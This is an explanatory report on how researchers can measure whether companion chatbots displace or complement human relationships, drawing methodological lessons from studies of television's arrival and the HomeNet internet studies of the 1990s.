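# Measuring whether conversational AI displaces or complements human relationships

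## What displacement and complementarity mean, and why they are hard to measure

Conversational AI is software that can hold a conversation in ordinary language. On Replika, people talk with an artificial friend or partner, and on Character.AI they talk with invented characters. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are mainly for answering questions and doing work, but people also tell them about their day, their quarrels and their love lives. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) adopts a definition from earlier research, in which a companion is a system with the social skills to "establish and maintain long-term relationships with users". That definition is based on what the system can do, but for studying social effects, how people use a system matters more than how it was designed. Companion AI is a chatbot that somebody builds or uses for friendship, romance or emotional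 support, so ChatGPT counts only when someone uses it for one of those purposes.

In May 2026, 27% of adult internet users in the United States had used a chatbot for a social, emotional or personal purpose in the previous six months, according to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). Most of this group used ordinary assistants. In those six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. The 27% figure is generous because the seven qualifying purposes included amusing oneself. Only a fifth of the group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to a chatbot when lonely. That is close to the 4% of US adults who use chatbots for companionship according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which also found that 10% use them for emotional support or advice.

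Does talking to conversational AI leave people with less human company, or more? In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 69% of US adults expect AI to weaken the bonds between people a lot or somewhat.

### The counterfactual and the estimand

Displacement occurs when using a technology lowers the amount or quality of a person's contact with other people, compared with what it would have been without the technology. Complementarity, which some researchers call stimulation, occurs when using the technology raises the amount or quality of that contact. Suppose a woman installs a companion app and sees her friends half as often over the following year. If she also had a baby that spring, she might have seen them just as rarely, or even less, without the app. Both effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what the same person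 would have done without the technology.

Users' accounts are therefore a good source of hypotheses but a poor way to test them. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, reported that her conversations with the AI had reduced her desire to talk with her boyfriend. Others described spending time with the AI at the expense of friends. A Replika user in *Digital Companionship* (2025) saw the chatbot as "more like a complement than a competition". Both women may be right, but each is comparing her life with a guess about what it would have been like without the AI.

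The quantity at issue is the average of a difference:

average effect = average of [ Y(use) − Y(no use) ]

Y is the outcome, such as the minutes a person spends with other people in a week. Y(use) is the outcome if that person uses the chatbot that week, and Y(no use) is the outcome for the same person and week if they don't. The effect of the chatbot is the difference, Y(use) − Y(no use). When the outcome is contact with other people, a negative average effect means displacement and a positive one means complementarity. A researcher can observe only one of the two values for each person in a given week, so the other has to be estimated from other people or from the same person at another time.

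The formula means little until someone specifies the type of use, the comparison, the population, the period and the outcome. A quantity specified this way is called an estimand. Lundberg and colleagues argue in *What Is Your Estimand?* that every quantitative study should state its estimand in terms that exist outside any statistical model. For drug trials, the guideline ICH E9 (R1), discussed in *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024), formally defines an estimand by five components: the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure, and a strategy for "intercurrent events", which are events that happen after the trial begins and change what its result means.

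For a chatbot trial, the five might be adults under 30 who live alone; a daily conversation with a companion app, compared with no chatbot; minutes spent with other people in the fourth week; the difference between the two groups' averages; and a rule for participants who stop using the app, or who use ChatGPT despite being in the no-chatbot group. A researcher can keep these participants in their original groups, which gives the effect of offering the app, or try to estimate what would have happened if everyone had followed instructions, which gives the effect of using it. If many participants don't follow instructions, the two results will differ a good deal.

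Within one set of data, AI companionship can be associated with less loneliness or more, depending on which people are compared. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. Those who used AI for companionship scored about 1.2 points lower on a three-question loneliness scale than non-users, after adjustment for health, household and other circumstances. But among users, loneliness was about 0.75 points higher for each additional point of emotional dependence on the AI.

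An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. If a chatbot reduces the time half its users spend with other people by 30 minutes a week and increases it by 30 minutes for the other half, the average effect is zero even though both displacement and complementarity occur.

### Gross and net displacement

An hour with a chatbot has to come out of something, because the day has only 24 of them, but it need not come out of time with people. Take an invented case. A man talks with a chatbot for an hour one evening. Without it he would have watched television for 40 of those minutes, slept for 10 and texted a friend for 10. The chatbot has pushed out 10 minutes of human contact, and that is the gross displacement. But the conversation turns to the friend's trouble at work, and afterwards the man rings the friend, as he would not otherwise have done, and they talk for 15 minutes.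 The net change in his human contact is

−10 + 15 = +5 minutes

and by the definition above this is complementarity, although some displacement took place along the way.

A researcher who asked the man what the chatbot had taken time from would hear about the texting and record a loss of 10 minutes. One who looked only at his call log would record a gain of 15. Both figures would be accurate, but neither is the net change, which is a gain of 5 minutes. That total also depends on what the 15-minute call replaced. If it replaced a chat with his wife, the net change is a loss of 10 minutes. And if the outcome is time spent face to face, neither the texts nor the call to the friend count.

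Most of the displaced time in this example comes from television, which might not be true in life. Which activity a chatbot displaces depends partly on functional equivalence, meaning whether the two activities meet the same want. A chatbot competes with television when someone uses it to pass the time, and with the friend when they use it to feel heard.

### Which outcome?

Studies of displacement have measured at least six aspects of human contact: minutes spent with others, the number of people seen, the size of a person's network, the support available from it, the quality of the contact, and loneliness. These may not change together. For example, a hypothetical retired man spends three hours a week playing cards with seven neighbours and one hour on the telephone with his daughter. Six months after he starts using a chatbot, he has stopped playing cards because he prefers the chatbot's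 company to that of most of the other players. He and his daughter now talk for two hours a week, often about something he first discussed with the chatbot.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes with other people, per week | 240 | 120 |
| People seen or spoken to, per week | 8 | 1 |
| Friends and close relatives he counts as his own | 5 | 5 |
| People who would drive him to hospital | 3 | 1 |
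| His rating of a typical conversation, out of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Loneliness, on a scale from 3 to 9 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose nothing would have changed without the chatbot. A researcher who asked the man about loneliness would then report a benefit, one who counted minutes would report that his time with other people had halved, and one who counted friends would report no effect. The loss of support may be the most serious change in the table, but he will not notice it until he needs the lift.

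Loneliness and social isolation in particular are easy to confuse. Loneliness is the feeling that one's relationships fall short of the ones one wants. Social isolation is having little contact with others. Some people are lonely in constant company, as *Quality over Quantity* points out, and others see few people and do not feel lonely. In *The association between feelings of loneliness and the number of social relationships*, a study of German adults, the correlation between loneliness and number of relationships was −0.13 among 2,821 healthy people, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The number of relationships therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how people rank on loneliness (the correlation squared). Among 1,221 people with depression, the correlation was somewhat stronger, at −0.23.

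So a finding about loneliness is very weak evidence about contact. The link may be even weaker with chatbots, because a chatbot can make someone feel less lonely without any other person being involved. Loneliness matters in its own right, but it cannot be used as a measure of displacement. Chen and colleagues measured loneliness with one scale and human ties with another, the six-item Lubben scale, which covers contact with family and friends, chances to discuss private matters, and available help. *ASSeTS*, a review for the World Health Organization's classification of loneliness interventions, collects definitions from earlier work, one of which divides support itself into structural support (the size of a network and the frequency of contact) and functional support (the person's own judgement of the support's quality).

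In at least one study of AI, the result depended on which outcome the researchers measured. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not significantly predict a decline in a broader and more stable measure of social connection.

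Minutes, friends and points on a loneliness scale do not share a unit, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores typically vary. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, asked 1,182 users of Character.AI how far they agreed with the statement "I feel lonely". The standard deviation of the answers was 1.87 points, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be about 0.19 points. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves someone from the middle of the ranking to the 54th percentile. The German study found a large difference in loneliness between people with depression, who averaged 6.5, and the healthy group, who averaged 4.3. The standard deviation in the healthy group was 3.4, so the gap was about 0.65 standard deviations.

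A standard deviation depends on the sample, so the same 0.19 points would count as a bigger effect in a group whose members all felt much alike. Many published figures also describe the change per standard deviation of use, not the gap between users and non-users. For example, Zhang and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.17 between intensity of chatbot use and time with people in person, which means that users one standard deviation higher on intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person.

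### Selection and reverse causation

Researchers cannot observe how the same person would have lived without a chatbot, so the obvious substitute is to compare people who use chatbots with people who do not. Selection complicates this comparison because users differ from non-users before they start, so a difference between the groups need not be an effect of use. Age is one example. One in five US adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, compared with one in ten of all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). People under 30 are also more likely to be single, to be students and to share a flat, so they would spend their time differently from older people even if chatbots did not exist.

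Invented numbers make the problem exact. Say that users spend 600 minutes a week with other people and non-users 700, and that the users would have spent 620 had they never touched a chatbot. Then

observed gap = effect on users + selection

(600 − 700) = (600 − 620) + (620 − 700)

−100 = −20 − 80

Chatbot use displaces 20 minutes of contact here, but the other 80 minutes of the gap existed already. A survey would show only the total of −100, which cannot be split without the 620, a counterfactual. Adjusting for age removes whatever part of the 80 comes from age, but leaves the part that comes from things the survey did not measure, often including temperament. In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, lonelier and more anxiously attached people found chatbots easier to talk to. The correlations were small, at 0.11 and 0.15, and neither trait went with more frequent use,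 so this kind of selection may be modest. But the true effect of chatbots on contact may also be modest, in which case a small bias is enough to obscure it.

Reverse causation means that the supposed effect of chatbot use is a cause of it. Folk and Dunn found a sign of this on their broader measure, where people who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more. A survey of these people only at the end of the year would find heavy users who felt poorly connected, just as it would if chatbots had made them less connected.

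### What each kind of study can rule out

A cross-sectional study, which compares different people at one time, can rule out very little about causes. It can show that two things go together, even after adjusting for the differences the researchers measured. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that the third who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup's researchers warned they could not tell whether loneliness led to the use, the use affected social life, or something else explained both. Chen and colleagues found the opposite association among older people in Guangzhou and gave much the same warning. The two results are equally consistent with AI companions harming the young and helping the old, and with lonely teenagers seeking out chatbots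 while sociable people over 60 hear about them first.

A panel study measures the same people repeatedly, so a researcher can compare each person with their own past. This removes the influence of fixed traits, such as upbringing or temperament, and can show which change came first. It does not remove the influence of other things that change between measurements. For example, someone who goes through a break-up in March may start using a chatbot in April and lose touch with shared friends by June. The data will show chatbot use followed by isolation, even though the break-up caused both.

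A panel study can also track change only in what it measures more than once. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and describe a path from sustained chatbot use, through less time with people, to lower well-being. But they asked about time with people only in the second survey. Their evidence linking chatbot use to time with people, the link that matters most for displacement, is therefore cross-sectional. It cannot show whether heavy users cut back on time with people or never spent much time with them. The study also lost about 63% of its first sample, and those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues apply a statistical correction for this but acknowledge that it cannot remove bias from factors they did not observe.

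In a randomised experiment, researchers assign chatbot use by chance. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average in both measured and unmeasured traits, which addresses selection. Random assignment also rules out reverse causation, because participants' loneliness cannot affect which group they are assigned to. Researchers can then use the average outcome in the group without the chatbot to estimate the missing average Y(no use) for the other group.

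Even so, random assignment protects only the comparison that the experimenters set up. Lonely participants may drop out of one group faster than the other. People who know that they are in a study of chatbots and loneliness may change their answers. A month-long trial cannot show what happens in the third year of use, and volunteers may not resemble the people who find companion apps on their own. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns from friends to a chatbot, the friends lose company too, and an average over users leaves out that loss. A trial with a few hundred scattered volunteers estimates what happens when one member of a circle of friends takes up a chatbot and the rest carry on as before. If the whole circle takes it up, the friend whom the man in the example wanted to ring may be unavailable because he is using a chatbot too.

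## Television studies: what people stopped doing when television arrived

Television reached some homes, towns and countries years before others, so researchers could measure how people spent their time before and after it arrived. In 1954, when about three million of Britain's fifteen million homes had television, the BBC's audience researchers suggested that the Nuffield Foundation sponsor a study of children. A few years later, there would have been too few non-viewers left to compare with viewers.

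### Functional equivalence

For *Television and the Child* (1958), Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince tested 4,500 children aged 10–11 and 13–14 in London, Portsmouth, Sunderland and Bristol. They paired each child who had television at home with one who did not, matching them on sex, age, intelligence and social class and, where possible, choosing both from the same classroom. This left 1,854 children. For a week, each child kept a diary of everything they did between leaving school and going to bed. The researchers did not mention television until later.

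Children matched on four traits could still have differed in other ways before television, and the opening of a transmitter in Norwich let the researchers check for this. They tested 2,200 children there when hardly any family had a set. A year later they returned and compared children whose families had since bought one with matched children whose families had not, 370 in all. In the four cities, viewers had gone to Sunday school less regularly than non-viewers, but in Norwich the same gap existed before the sets arrived because the families quickest to buy television were less religious.

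Viewers watched for 11 to 13 hours a week, more than they spent on any other single leisure activity. To explain where those hours came from, Himmelweit and colleagues proposed that children most readily give up activities that meet the same needs as television but less well. They called this principle functional similarity. Later researchers usually call it functional equivalence and have also applied it to the internet. The principle predicts that television will cut into cinema and radio before it cuts into friendship, because television provides stories, music and news but not friendship.

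Radio listening fitted the prediction best. The children whose families were about to buy a set had been keener listeners than the others, but they almost stopped listening once they had television. Half of the older viewers and a third of the younger ones still listened for about an hour a week, mostly to sport, discussions, panel games and music rather than plays, which they now watched on television.

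Younger viewers went to the cinema less often once they had television, and this was still true after years of viewing. Adolescents cut their visits only slightly, and those who had owned a set for a year went as often as adolescents without one. Both age groups could see the same films, but the cinema also gave adolescents a place to meet friends away from their parents, which a television in the living room did not.

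Functional equivalence can easily become circular. If a researcher decides that two activities are equivalent only after one has replaced the other, no result could count against the idea. The researcher has to say beforehand what people want from each activity, and the answer may depend on the programme. *How Young Children Spend Their Time* found that children who spent more time in social interaction watched less entertainment television, but time spent on educational programmes was unrelated to time spent on other activities.

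### Time taken from other people

The theory's prediction that television would not displace friendship held only partly among the British children. Visits to other children's homes did not change and entertaining at home increased, but casual companionship, the time children spent together doing nothing in particular, fell. Himmelweit and colleagues saw this as part of a wider pattern in which "fringe" activities, those with no definite purpose or fixed time, give way first. A boy keeps going to a Saturday football match, for example, because his teammates expect him, but he has no such commitment to hang about on the corner.

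Television also kept families at home together, but they talked less while watching as the children grew older, and adolescents may have done fewer other things with their parents. A researcher who measured time in the same room would have concluded that television complemented family relationships, but might have concluded that it displaced them if they had measured time in conversation instead.

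The best early record of how adults spent their time comes from the Multinational Time-Budget Research Project, which the Hungarian scholar Alexander Szalai organised in the 1960s. People in 12 countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain kept diaries of a whole day, so any extra time on one activity shows up as less time on others. In a 1972 analysis, John Robinson used the diaries to compare television owners with non-owners. *IT Use and Social/Media Time Displacement* reports that owners spent nearly 90 minutes a day watching, almost a tenth of their waking time.

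| Activity | Owners compared with non-owners, hours per week |
|---|---|
| Television | about +10 |
| Radio, cinema, books and magazines | about −2.5 |
| Social life outside the home, including travel to it | about −2.5 |
| Sleep, grooming, gardening, laundry and similar | about −4 |

The prediction held in proportional terms. Television owners spent 60% less time than non-owners on radio, 53% less at the cinema and 30% less on books and magazines. But people had spent less than ten hours a week on these activities before television, so even steep cuts freed only about two and a half hours. Social life outside the home fell by a similar amount, partly offset by more visiting at home. An activity that is a poor substitute for television can therefore still lose considerable time to it when little time is left to take from good substitutes. Classifying visiting as equivalent to television because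 owners were "visiting" the people on the screen would repeat the circular reasoning described above.

These figures are cross-sectional, and people who already spent more time at home may have been more likely to buy a set. The pattern remained after adjustment for age, education and other traits, and it appeared across countries where ownership ranged from 28% of households in Bulgaria to 95% in the United States. Selection could explain the whole pattern only if it produced much the same differences where owners were unusual as where non-owners were. That is possible, but selection is a less convincing explanation here than it would be in a single country.

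### Clubs and community life

The British study and the diaries both compared individuals, so neither could show what happened to a town's shared life. In the early 1970s the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues found a Canadian town that was about to get television and had lacked it only because the signal did not reach it. They called the town Notel and compared it with two similar towns, Unitel, which received one channel, and Multitel, which received several. They studied all three in 1973, just before Notel's reception began, and again two years later. Williams published the results as a book in 1986.

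The design allows a simple calculation:

effect on Notel = (Notel after − Notel before) − (other towns after − other towns before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average resident of Notel went to 12 community events a year before television and 8 afterwards, while attendance in the other two towns fell from 7 to 6. The estimated effect is (8 − 12) − (6 − 7) = −3 events a year. Subtracting each town's own starting point removes lasting differences between the towns, and subtracting the change in the other towns removes changes common to all three. The result is the effect of television, provided that Notel would otherwise have changed as the others did.

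Before television arrived, people in Notel took part in more community activities than people in the other two towns. Afterwards their participation fell, among adults as well as the young. The decline extended beyond cinema and radio and included activities with a fixed time and place, which had declined little among the British children.

In *The Town Without Television*, an illustrated account of the study, McMillen calls the natural experiment unrepeatable. The experiment's weakness is that only one town gained television. If Notel's most energetic organiser had moved away in 1974, the loss would have been counted as an effect of television, and testing more residents would not have corrected the error.

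Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, had about 600 villages instead of three. All were in East and Central Java, in Indonesia, where transmitters stand near the big cities and mountains block the signal to some villages but not to others nearby. Households reported receiving about five of the nine channels he asked about. Olken asked the head of every hamlet to list all the groups that met there, from Koran study circles to savings clubs, and asked villagers which ones they had attended in the previous three months. He then estimated an equation of this form:

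log(groups in a village) = district effect + β × channels + other village characteristics

The district effect limits the comparison to villages within the same district, an area about 33 kilometres across on average. The coefficient β is roughly the proportional change in the number of groups for each extra channel, and Olken estimated it at −0.068. The average village had 179 groups, so one more channel meant about 12 fewer groups.

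Each extra channel was also associated with 14 more minutes a day of television and radio, split evenly between the two. Olken could not separate their effects because villages with good television reception tend to have good radio reception too. According to hamlet heads, attendance at group meetings was about 11% lower per adult with each extra channel. According to villagers themselves, it was 4% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of types of group they attended was lower by a similar proportion, and the evidence for that difference was somewhat stronger.

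Olken checked whether people might have swapped the savings club for evenings watching television at a neighbour's house. Social visits seemed if anything to fall too, though not reliably in every version of the analysis. The share of villagers who said that most people can be trusted, which averaged 25%, fell by about 4 percentage points per channel.

The extra 14 minutes a day of viewing and listening comes to about 21 hours over three months. In the same period, an 11% fall from an average of 11 meetings is a little over one meeting per villager, so most of the extra time must have come from elsewhere. Television probably took little of its time from community life, but the loss to community life was still serious. Similarly, someone might take only a few minutes a week from friends to talk to a chatbot, but lose the phone call that kept a friendship going.

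The mountains are useful only if the villages behind them do not differ in other ways that affect sociability. Before private television arrived, villages that would later get good reception looked much like the others on most measures, and the few differences were no longer statistically significant when Olken dropped two extreme subdistricts out of 155. He also checked national surveys from before and after 1993, when private stations began broadcasting outside a few large cities. Each extra channel lowered the chance that a person had taken part in any social group in the past three months by 2.4 percentage points. When he used only the differences in reception that a physical model attributed to terrain, the estimate was 8 points, but the already small effect on the number of types of organisation in a village became too small to distinguish from zero. It therefore seems well established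 that television lowered participation, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

Olken also measured a different effect from Williams. Williams studied a town going from no television to some, whereas Olken studied the effect of better television on places that already had it. In the Javanese villages, 70% of households already had a set, and extra channels did not lead more households to buy one. For chatbots, the corresponding question would be what happens when a new model is much better company than the last one.

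### Putnam's argument about American civic life

In *Tuning In, Tuning Out*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1995) asked why Americans had withdrawn from clubs, meetings and one another since the 1960s. He called what they were losing social capital, meaning the networks, norms and trust that let people act together. He thought television was the most likely cause, but described the evidence against it as "not yet strong enough to convict".

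Putnam began with evidence of the decline. Membership in many conventional associations had fallen by roughly 25% to 50% over two or three decades. Time diaries from 1965, 1975 and 1985 implied that time spent socialising informally had fallen by perhaps a quarter, and time in clubs and organisations by about half. He acknowledged that membership records may miss newer groups and that the diary samples were small and not entirely comparable, but he found it striking that such different measures agreed.

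He next argued against the obvious alternative explanations for the decline. Educated people join more groups, and Americans had become better educated, which should have raised social capital by 15% to 20%. People with longer working hours belonged to more groups, so overwork was not to blame. Money troubles did not explain the decline either, since it was slightly greater among the affluent than among the poor.

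The case against television rests on three further premises. First, heavy viewers trust others less and join fewer groups than light viewers, even after adjustment for education and income. Second, the timing fits, because television spread from about a tenth of American homes in 1950 to about nine tenths by 1959, and the generations that grew up with it were less engaged than earlier ones. Third, viewing causes disengagement, because it takes up time and may also make people more suspicious of others.

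One objection to the premise about timing is that generations differ for other reasons. Americans born in the 1920s grew up without television, but they also grew up in the Depression and lived through the Second World War, either of which might have made them joiners. Almost everyone born in the 1950s had both television and a peacetime childhood. A national survey cannot separate two influences that reach a whole generation together, however many people it includes. Studying a country where television came twenty years later could help, because its first television generation would have a different history.

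Putnam's own evidence on working hours counts against the premise about time. People who worked longer watched almost 30% less television but spent no less time on organisations, which suggests that people often watch television in whatever time is left. By one estimate that Putnam cites, free time in the United States grew by about five hours a week between 1965 and 1985. Viewing grew by about the same amount, so the extra viewing could have come entirely from new leisure rather than from clubs. Even then, without television people might have spent some of those five hours with one another. But a fall in club membership alongside a rise in viewing does not show which activities the viewing replaced.

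In a 1996 reply to Putnam, Pippa Norris found that Americans who watched more hours of television took part less in civic life, but those who watched news and current affairs took part more. Patricia Moy, Dietram Scheufele and Lance Holbert also distinguished the kind of viewing from the amount when they tested Putnam's claim about displaced time in 1999. The distinction matters because, if television reduced civic participation only by taking up time, an hour of news should reduce it as much as an hour of game shows.

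Norris's result is a correlation, and people who already care about public affairs presumably choose to watch the news. Bühler's work on districts that received either public or private television provides stronger evidence that content matters. Television's arrival reduced voter turnout only in the districts that received public television. Since the medium was the same everywhere, the difference suggests that what the stations broadcast affected turnout. The result is also a reason not to assume that public television encourages civic participation.

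Olken points out that Putnam's later book *Bowling Alone* (2000) acknowledges the shortage of evidence that television causes people to take less part in civic life, and relies on a single study, Williams's three towns, for that causal link. Olken's own results support the link, at least for Java. They give less support to Putnam's earlier claim that weaker civic ties lead to worse government. Villages with more channels had lower attendance at meetings about a local road project, but those who attended raised as many problems, and no more of the money went missing.

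### Whether displaced activities return

Some activities that television displaced later recovered, even though people kept watching. Among the British children, book reading fell when a set arrived, but children who had owned one for several years read as many books as those without. Comic reading did not recover in the same way. Himmelweit and colleagues argued that books at first seem to offer the same satisfactions as television, and that children later discover how much more choice books give them. The evidence for this recovery is weaker than the evidence for the initial drop, because it comes from comparing new and long-time viewers, who were different children whose families had bought sets at different times.

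The effect of cutting back on television is less clear. Diana Mutz, Donald Roberts and D. P. van Vuuren (1993) examined a panel of schoolchildren in South Africa, where national television did not begin until 1976. They found that activities that had declined as viewing rose did not simply return when viewing fell. The study is only indirect evidence about taking television away, because these children still had it, and those who chose to watch less may have found something else to do. But there is an obvious reason to expect the same result, because some of the old activities may no longer be available, as when a club has closed.

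This matters for any experiment that withdraws a service, a method that later became common in research on social media. If people who give up an app for a month don't see their friends more often, the app may never have displaced any contact, or it may have displaced contact that takes more than a month to rebuild.

### What a staggered arrival identifies

Comparing viewers with non-viewers in the same town can miss most of what television does to that town. Take an invented choir of 20 people that needs at least 12 to carry on. Television arrives, nine members start staying at home on choir night, and the remaining 11 give up. All 20 have lost two hours a week of company. A researcher who compares the nine viewers with the 11 non-viewers finds

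(−2) − (−2) = 0 hours

and concludes that television had no effect. A researcher who compares the town with a similar one that has no television yet finds a loss of two hours for every member, including the 11 who never watched.

A staggered arrival, in which a technology reaches some places before others for reasons unrelated to how people there live, makes the second comparison possible. This comparison measures the average effect on everyone in a community. The British study could not measure that, partly because of the matching that was its greatest strength. Himmelweit and colleagues paired children from the same classroom so that they would share a school and a neighbourhood, but a child without television might then have nobody to play with because the other child in the pair was indoors watching it. Olken counted groups for entire villages, so his figures include the losses of people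 who did not watch. Visits to and from households without a set fell most, as one would expect if owners were staying at home and their neighbours were losing their company.

A community average does not show how much of the loss fell on viewers and how much on everyone else. Comparing averages also assumes that the places were changing in similar ways before television arrived, and it requires many places. Notel was a single town, so even a thousand residents would provide only one case of television arriving.

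Chatbots have rarely arrived this way. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people in most countries could open it in a browser on the same day. How soon they took it up depended mainly on their age, work, schooling or curiosity, which reintroduces selection bias. Differences in internet access don't isolate the effect of chatbots the way mountains did for television, because a village with a poor connection also lacks video calls and social media. Mobile phones also spread without a clean dividing line, and Röhlke (2025) wrote in *Does mobile phone use in early adolescence displace enrichment, physical activity* that robust evidence was still lacking on whether they displace adolescents' other activities.

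Governments occasionally create a boundary between places with and without a chatbot. Italy's data protection authority caused ChatGPT to go offline there for about a month in the spring of 2023, while it remained available in neighbouring countries. But ChatGPT had already been out for four months, and Italians could get around the block with software that disguised their location. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Italian social life would have developed if chatbots had never arrived.

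## The HomeNet studies, 1995 to 2002: an early internet finding that did not last

The internet spread house by house, and geography did not determine who got it first, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh supplied it themselves. In 1995 and 1996 they gave 93 local families a computer, a telephone line and an internet account, and recorded how the families used them. *HomeNet* (Kraut, Scherlis and colleagues, 1996) described the first five months of the trial. Robert Kraut, a psychologist who has more recently studied AI companions, expected the internet to bring people together because the families used it mostly to write to one another and to friends.

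### The 1998 finding

The team recruited the families through four high school journalism programmes and four community development organisations. Software on a server logged each person's hours online, email and website visits. Participants answered a survey before they went online and another in May 1997.

In *Internet Paradox* (1998), Kraut and his colleagues analysed 169 people in 73 of the households over their first one to two years online. Heavier users lost ground to lighter users on communication with the family at home, on the size of their social circle, on loneliness and on depression. The analysis rested on an equation of this form:

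score in May 1997 = a + b × score at the start + c × internet use + other traits

The coefficient c compares people who started with the same score but then used the internet different amounts. For loneliness, c was positive, so heavy users ended up lonelier than light users who had been just as lonely at the start. The team also checked for reverse causation. *Internet Use and Psychological Well-Being*, a later review by Kraut and Moira Burke, reports that early loneliness, depression, stress and social support did not predict how much people later used the internet. However, the sample of 169 people may have been too small to detect a weak link.

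The effects were small. The team estimated that each extra hour online per week was associated with a loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66, and with rises of about 1% on the depression scale and 0.4% on the loneliness scale. Sara Kiesler, another of the researchers, said in an interview published by the Markle Foundation that they had found no threshold at which the harm began.

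Kraut suggested in the same interview that the problem came from what people gave up to go online. He said people can describe what the internet gives them but not easily what they would otherwise have done, so he compared heavy with light users instead of asking them. Lost time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the first 48 families averaged only about an hour a week online. As with television in Java, so few hours would not matter much unless they replaced something important.

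### What the critics objected to

The study had no control group. Zinberg reported in *Bad News From Cyberspace?* that it had started with one, but that its members dropped out early, saying they were bored. Because all the remaining families had the internet, the researchers could estimate the effect of using it more, but not the effect of having it.

These two estimands can differ even in direction. Students at Stanford University who reviewed the study noticed that participants' communication with their families and their social networks had grown on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that light users increased the time they spent talking with their families by 10 minutes a day, and heavy users by 4. Heavier use would then be associated with a smaller gain, as the paper found. If similar families without the internet gained nothing over the same period, the internet appears to have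 increased family conversation in both groups, but if those families gained 12 minutes, it appears to have reduced it in both.

Zinberg also criticised the choice of families, pointing out that the sample was not random, so the results might not apply to anyone else. School journalists and people active in community organisations have unusually busy social lives, which can change abruptly. A student who leaves school in June loses the newspaper and most of the people who worked on it. If students who were about to leave also spent more time online, some of that loss would appear in the equation as an effect of the internet. In the Markle Foundation interview, Kraut himself answered "We doubt it" to his own question of whether the results would be the same in a different era or with more isolated people.

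Other critics questioned the measures, including Joseph Shapiro in a 1999 comment called "Loneliness: Paradox or Artifact?" The researchers had logged internet use automatically, but they relied on people's own estimates of how long they talked with their families and how many people they knew. Errors in these estimates matter more if heavy and light internet users make different ones, for example if people who feel guilty about spending the evening at a screen remember less conversation than there was.

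### The same families, up to three years on

The team surveyed the families again in February 1998, nearly three years after half of the participants had first gone online and about two years after the rest had. The results covered 208 people who had answered at least two of the three surveys. They appeared in Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues' *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2001), which was printed in a journal in 2002, and in a book chapter adapted from it, Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues' *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (2001). The first finding had been front-page news, but the press paid much less attention to the follow-up (Pew Research Center, *Does the internet degrade friendship, kinship, civic involvement, and social capital?*).

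| Outcome | With more internet use, first 12–18 months (1998 paper) | With more internet use, over 2–3 years (follow-up) |
|---|---|---|
| Local and distant social circles | Declined | No overall effect |
| Communication with family | Declined | No overall effect |
| Stress | Increased | Increased |
| Depressive symptoms | Increased | Increased at first, then decreased |
| Loneliness | Increased | Increased at first, then no effect |

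Kiesler and colleagues tested whether internet use affected depression and loneliness differently in the earlier and later periods, and found that it did. For social circles and family communication, they report only that there was no overall effect, which is weaker evidence of a change because an estimate can lose statistical significance while hardly moving. For example, estimates of −0.08 and −0.05, each with a margin of error of 0.07, are compatible, but only the first is statistically significant. The follow-up is therefore stronger evidence that the internet stopped making people feel worse than that it stopped reducing their contact with others.

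The equation for the later period starts from each person's score in May 1997, so "no effect" on loneliness means only that heavy users grew no lonelier from then on than light users with the same score. It does not show that people who had already become lonelier recovered. For depression, heavier use went with an actual improvement. Stress continued to rise with use, and Kraut guessed, in Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001), that the internet had become "just another thing on their to-do list".

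The researchers followed the same families, so a change in the kind of people who used the internet cannot explain why the early finding did not last. At least five explanations remain.

One possible explanation for why the early finding did not last is that, over time, people learn to use a new technology without neglecting their friends, or tire of it. Another is that they started using it differently, such as writing to relatives instead of visiting chat rooms. Logs of whom people wrote to could help test this second explanation, but the 1998 analysis did not distinguish close friends from strangers.

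The researchers leaned towards a third explanation, that the internet had improved during the study. The number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so a participant's sister or best friend was much more likely to have email by then. Instant messaging had also arrived. If this explanation is right, the declines should have ended sooner for participants whose friends went online earlier.

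Drop-out could produce the same pattern even if no one had changed. The project had given accounts to 256 people, by Zinberg's count, and not all of the 208 in the follow-up answered every survey. Someone who answered only the first two surveys is counted in the earlier period but not the later one. If the people the internet had made most miserable stopped answering in 1997, the later period would look better. Restricting the analysis to people who answered all three surveys would remove this problem, but would leave a smaller and perhaps more contented sample.

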